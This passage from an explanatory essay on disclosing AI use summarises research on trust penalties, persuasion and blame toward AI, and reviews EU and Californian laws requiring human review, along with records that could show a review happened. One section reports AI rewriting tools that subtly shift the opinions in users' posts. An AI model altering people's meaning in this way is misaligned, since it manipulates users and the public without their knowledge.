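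Disclosing AI use reduced trust in all 13 experiments of *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which had more than 5,000 participants. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had helped with grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when the disclosure added that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it.

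The best evidence against a universal penalty for disclosing AI use comes from software engineering. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned notes on whether the author had used AI. The notes had no detectable effect on how competent the author seemed (d = −0.07). An earlier study at a Chinese technology company found a penalty of 0.31 standard deviations, but it came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI. At Microsoft, 98% of the participants used AI to generate code. Some participants may have missed the note, which would make any penalty look smaller.

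Frequent AI users in Molnar's experiments penalised disclosed AI use only slightly less than others did, so experience with AI doesn't always remove the penalty. The type of work may matter more, because a thank-you note is partly a sign of effort, while code can be good without much of it. Readers in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* attributed their harsher ratings to a loss of sincerity and effort. Dana may therefore lose little by disclosing AI help with a project update but a lot by disclosing it in an apology.

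### What disclosure does to persuasion and checking

A reader can think less of a sender and still find the argument convincing. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for a policy, such as paying college athletes. The researchers told some participants that an "expert AI model" had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The arguments shifted support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), although almost everyone who saw the label believed it.

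The researchers chose policies on which few people have firm views, and calling the AI an expert may have reassured readers. Still, the result gives little reason to expect a plain label to protect anyone from a slanted argument. In Orchinik and Rand's experiment, a warning halved a chatbot's persuasive effect, but unlike a plain label, it explained how a model might mislead.

In an experiment with 40 news readers, Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, found that both one-line and detailed notes about AI use led people to check sources more often, but only the detailed notes reduced trust. A short note might therefore encourage much of the same checking with less loss of trust, though 40 people are too few to settle this.

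Disclosure can also make people pay less attention to accurate information. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Long et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which readers retained 17% less of a public health message when they knew from the start that AI had generated it. But readers who learned this only afterwards trusted the source much less.

### Why honesty can cost more than silence

Readers assume that senders who don't mention AI wrote their own messages, so they judge senders who disclose AI use more harshly than those who use it without saying so.

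Suppose a sender cares only about making a good impression, and q is the chance that someone exposes the AI use. Silence pays if

(1 − q) × impression if undetected + q × impression if exposed > impression after disclosure

Zhu and Molnar's scores are 0.43 when AI use goes undetected and −0.94 when it is disclosed. Schilke and Reimann found that exposure by someone else damages trust more than disclosure does. If we assume a score of −2 after exposure, which is an invented number, silence gives a better expected score than disclosure unless the chance of exposure is above 56%. For an ordinary email, that chance is probably far lower.

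People who didn't use AI can be penalized too. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) let 491 people in the UK spend their own money to cut the bonuses of others who had counted emojis in a grid. Participants destroyed an average of 36% of the bonus of someone who had used AI for every task. They also punished people who only reported not using AI more than people whose non-use had been observed, which suggests they doubted the reports.

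*What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) found that readers considered disclosure most necessary when the writer had let the AI take the lead, but writers were more likely to consider it unnecessary in those cases. Shame can also discourage disclosure. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) "would probably be ashamed to admit using the tools".

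Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclose using AI are trusted less even when disclosure is compulsory. An employer that used AI detectors to enforce compulsory disclosure would also sometimes accuse honest people, because even good detectors make mistakes.

Better wording might help disclosures. *How to Disclose?* (2026), a study of crowdfunding, found that disclosing AI use made projects less likely to reach their goal, but specific, factual statements did better than promotional ones. For a message, the most useful fact may be what the sender checked. For *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), Farooq, Khan and Raza interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in Punjab, Pakistan. The participants treated disclosure as information about whether the teacher had reviewed the work. The student accepted AI wording that carried the teacher's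 own judgement but rejected feedback that a teacher had pasted in unread.

Farooq and colleagues suggest that a feedback tool should log the teacher's changes and draft a statement, for the teacher to confirm, that names the marking criteria and the comments the teacher rewrote. Such a statement would be more informative than the general assurance of human review that failed in Schilke and Reimann's experiments. Nobody has tested whether it would preserve trust, and the study includes only one student. Some government-school teachers also refused to let AI mark quizzes that had answer keys, because they expected students to want to see the teacher's own effort, and a statement of review would not satisfy those students.

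### When people blame the AI

Knowing that an AI took part can also change whom people hold responsible. In *AI as a moral crumple zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020), students chatted with a partner about who should get a place in a lifeboat. The partner worked for the researchers and followed a script that led to either agreement or failure. Some students used an ordinary messaging app, and others used one that offered smart replies. Afterwards, the students divided responsibility for the outcome into percentages that added up to 100.

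When a conversation failed, students assigned their partner 83.5% of the responsibility with the ordinary app and 64% with the AI app. Their own share hardly changed, and they assigned the remaining 16% or so to the AI. Yet the partner never used a smart reply, so the AI had written none of the messages that caused the failure. When a conversation succeeded, students assigned the AI almost no responsibility.

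The question's format may explain part of this, because only students with the AI app could assign a share to the AI. The analysis also covers just 98 conversations, of which 48 failed. Still, the result shows how an AI can become a convenient excuse. If Dana's agent promises the Friday report and she doesn't deliver it, her manager may blame the software, and Dana may be happy to let that happen.

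The term "moral crumple zone" originally described a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled, like the part of a car that absorbs a crash. A nurse who has to approve a translation she can't read would be in this position. Laws that require a signature can create the same problem if they don't also ensure that the signer can check what they are signing.

### Laws that depend on human review

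Some laws require a person to review AI text, and others waive disclosure if someone has done so.

| Law | What it covers | What it requires | Record of review named in the provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it | None for each review |
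| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclosure, unless the text has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility | None |
| California's AB 3030 | AI-generated messages to patients about their health | A disclaimer and instructions for reaching a person, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message | None |
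| US health rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act | Machine translation of critical, technical or accuracy-sensitive text by covered health programmes | Review by a qualified human translator | None |
| California's SB 524 | Police reports written fully or partly with AI | Disclosure in the report, and an officer's signature confirming that they reviewed it and that the facts are true | The signature, the first AI draft, the name of the person who used the AI, and the recordings it used |

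The translation rule took effect in July 2024, AB 3030 in January 2025 and SB 524 in January 2026. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 but applies in stages, and Article 50(4) applies from August 2026. Article 14 was due to apply to many high-risk systems from the same month, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those duties to as late as December 2027. Operators should therefore check the current text for the date that applies to their system.

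These laws leave most everyday messages alone. Dana's email doesn't inform the public, and AB 3030 exempts administrative messages such as appointment reminders.

### Whether a signature counts as review

Suppose a doctor in California opens a 120-word AI reply about a patient's test result and sends it four seconds later. That is too little time to read it, so the doctor has not "read and reviewed" the message, and under AB 3030 it should carry a disclaimer. But the law doesn't require the clinic to record how the review took place. If the clinic counts pressing "send" as review, the patient sees no disclaimer and has no reason to ask whether the doctor read the message.

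The exception is reasonable in principle because it gives clinics an incentive to have a professional check messages. The trust penalty strengthens that incentive, since a reviewed message can go out without a label that might put patients off. But the clinic gets the same benefit if the professional approves a message carelessly, unless someone can distinguish that from a careful check.

Article 50(4) has a similar weakness. A publisher could call an editor's quick glance a "process of human review", although someone must also take editorial responsibility. Having to answer for mistakes probably makes people careful when they expect others to find them. But like the accuracy bonus in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, responsibility doesn't give people knowledge or time they lack.

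The translation rule does more to ensure that reviewers know enough to catch errors. A qualified translator would notice the mistake with "hold", which a nurse who speaks no Spanish would approve. But the rule doesn't require the hospital to keep the machine translation or the translator's corrections, so an inspector may later find only the finished text.

SB 524 has the most extensive record-keeping requirements. A defence lawyer who obtains the first draft can see what the officer changed, which isn't possible where the software discards it. But comparing the two versions doesn't prove that the officer checked the facts. An error the officer missed will appear in both the draft and the signed report, and only the recording would reveal it, so the duty to identify the recordings matters as much as the duty to keep the draft.

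### Biased rewriting under EU law

None of these duties is aimed at a tool that slightly shifts the opinions in millions of posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that this kind of biased rewriting is problematic but still legal in the EU. They reach this conclusion by going through the provisions that might apply:

- Providers of general-purpose models must document their testing, but it is unclear whether they have to test for slanted edits.
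- Providers of the largest models must also reduce systemic risks. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that a bias in edited text would qualify.
- The AI Act classes systems as high-risk if their intended purpose is to influence votes. A button that improves posts has a different purpose.
- Article 50(4) doesn't cover most users' posts, for the same reason that it doesn't cover Dana's email.
- The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to civic discourse and elections. Researchers have not yet shown that biased edits cause such harm.

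Recital 53, part of the AI Act's explanatory text, supports their view. Its examples of lower-risk AI include tools that improve the language of an existing document, for instance by making its tone more professional. This assumes that changing the tone leaves the meaning intact, which was not true of Dana's email.

The first of two possible replies is that the Digital Services Act covers "foreseeable" negative effects as well as actual ones, so a platform may have to assess a risk before anyone has proved the harm. The measured bias in edits and the simulations by Tsirtsis and colleagues arguably make a risk to civic discourse foreseeable. This reply applies only to very large platforms, and the researchers doubt that the EU will enforce the law against them.

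Second, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that machines can detect. It exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the meaning of what the user entered. If an audit found that a tool reversed many of the opinions in users' text, that would be evidence that it substantially alters meaning, though its provider might still claim the exemption for standard editing. Even if the text were marked, the mark would show only that AI was involved, not the direction in which it shifted the opinions.

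Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore seem right about small companies and private messages, but somewhat too pessimistic about large platforms. They also suggest that labelling all AI content could make users more critical, though labels did not make messages less persuasive in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues.

### Records that would show a review took place

Useful records let someone who wasn't there work out what the reviewer could see and what they did with it, but no single record is enough for this.

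| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Signature or click | Who takes responsibility, and when | Whether they read the text |
| AI draft and final text | What changed | Whether the reviewer missed an error |
| Original message, file or recording | Whether the final text is accurate | Whether the reviewer looked at it |
| Log of when the reviewer opened the draft and the source | That a review was too short or skipped the source | That a longer review was careful |
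| Key facts the reviewer noted before seeing the draft | What they knew independently of the AI | Whether they compared every fact with the draft |
| Reviewer's training and languages | Whether they could have judged the text | Whether they did so this time |
| Results of tests with planted errors | How many errors they usually catch | Whether they caught the one in this message |

Unchanged drafts are the hardest to audit, because a low edit rate doesn't show whether anyone read them. The time log can sometimes show that no one did, as with the four-second reply, but a draft may stay open for a minute only because the doctor was interrupted. For unchanged drafts, an auditor needs the notes the doctor made beforehand and the share of planted errors the doctor caught.

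The clinic could combine these records in a short entry: "Dr Lee opened the patient's file and the draft, corrected the dose from 50 mg to 5 mg, and approved the message at 14:10." The software can fill in the times and the change, and the doctor can confirm the rest. If the software wrote the whole entry and the doctor only clicked to accept it, the entry would be another unchecked AI draft.

Such records contain private messages and allow managers to monitor staff closely. An operator should limit who can see them, set a date for deleting them, and tell reviewers how it will use them. If it punishes people for short reading times, they will leave drafts open for longer. The fullest records are worth keeping for a change of medication or a police report. For Dana's email, her draft and the version she sent would be enough to show her manager where "unless" was dropped.
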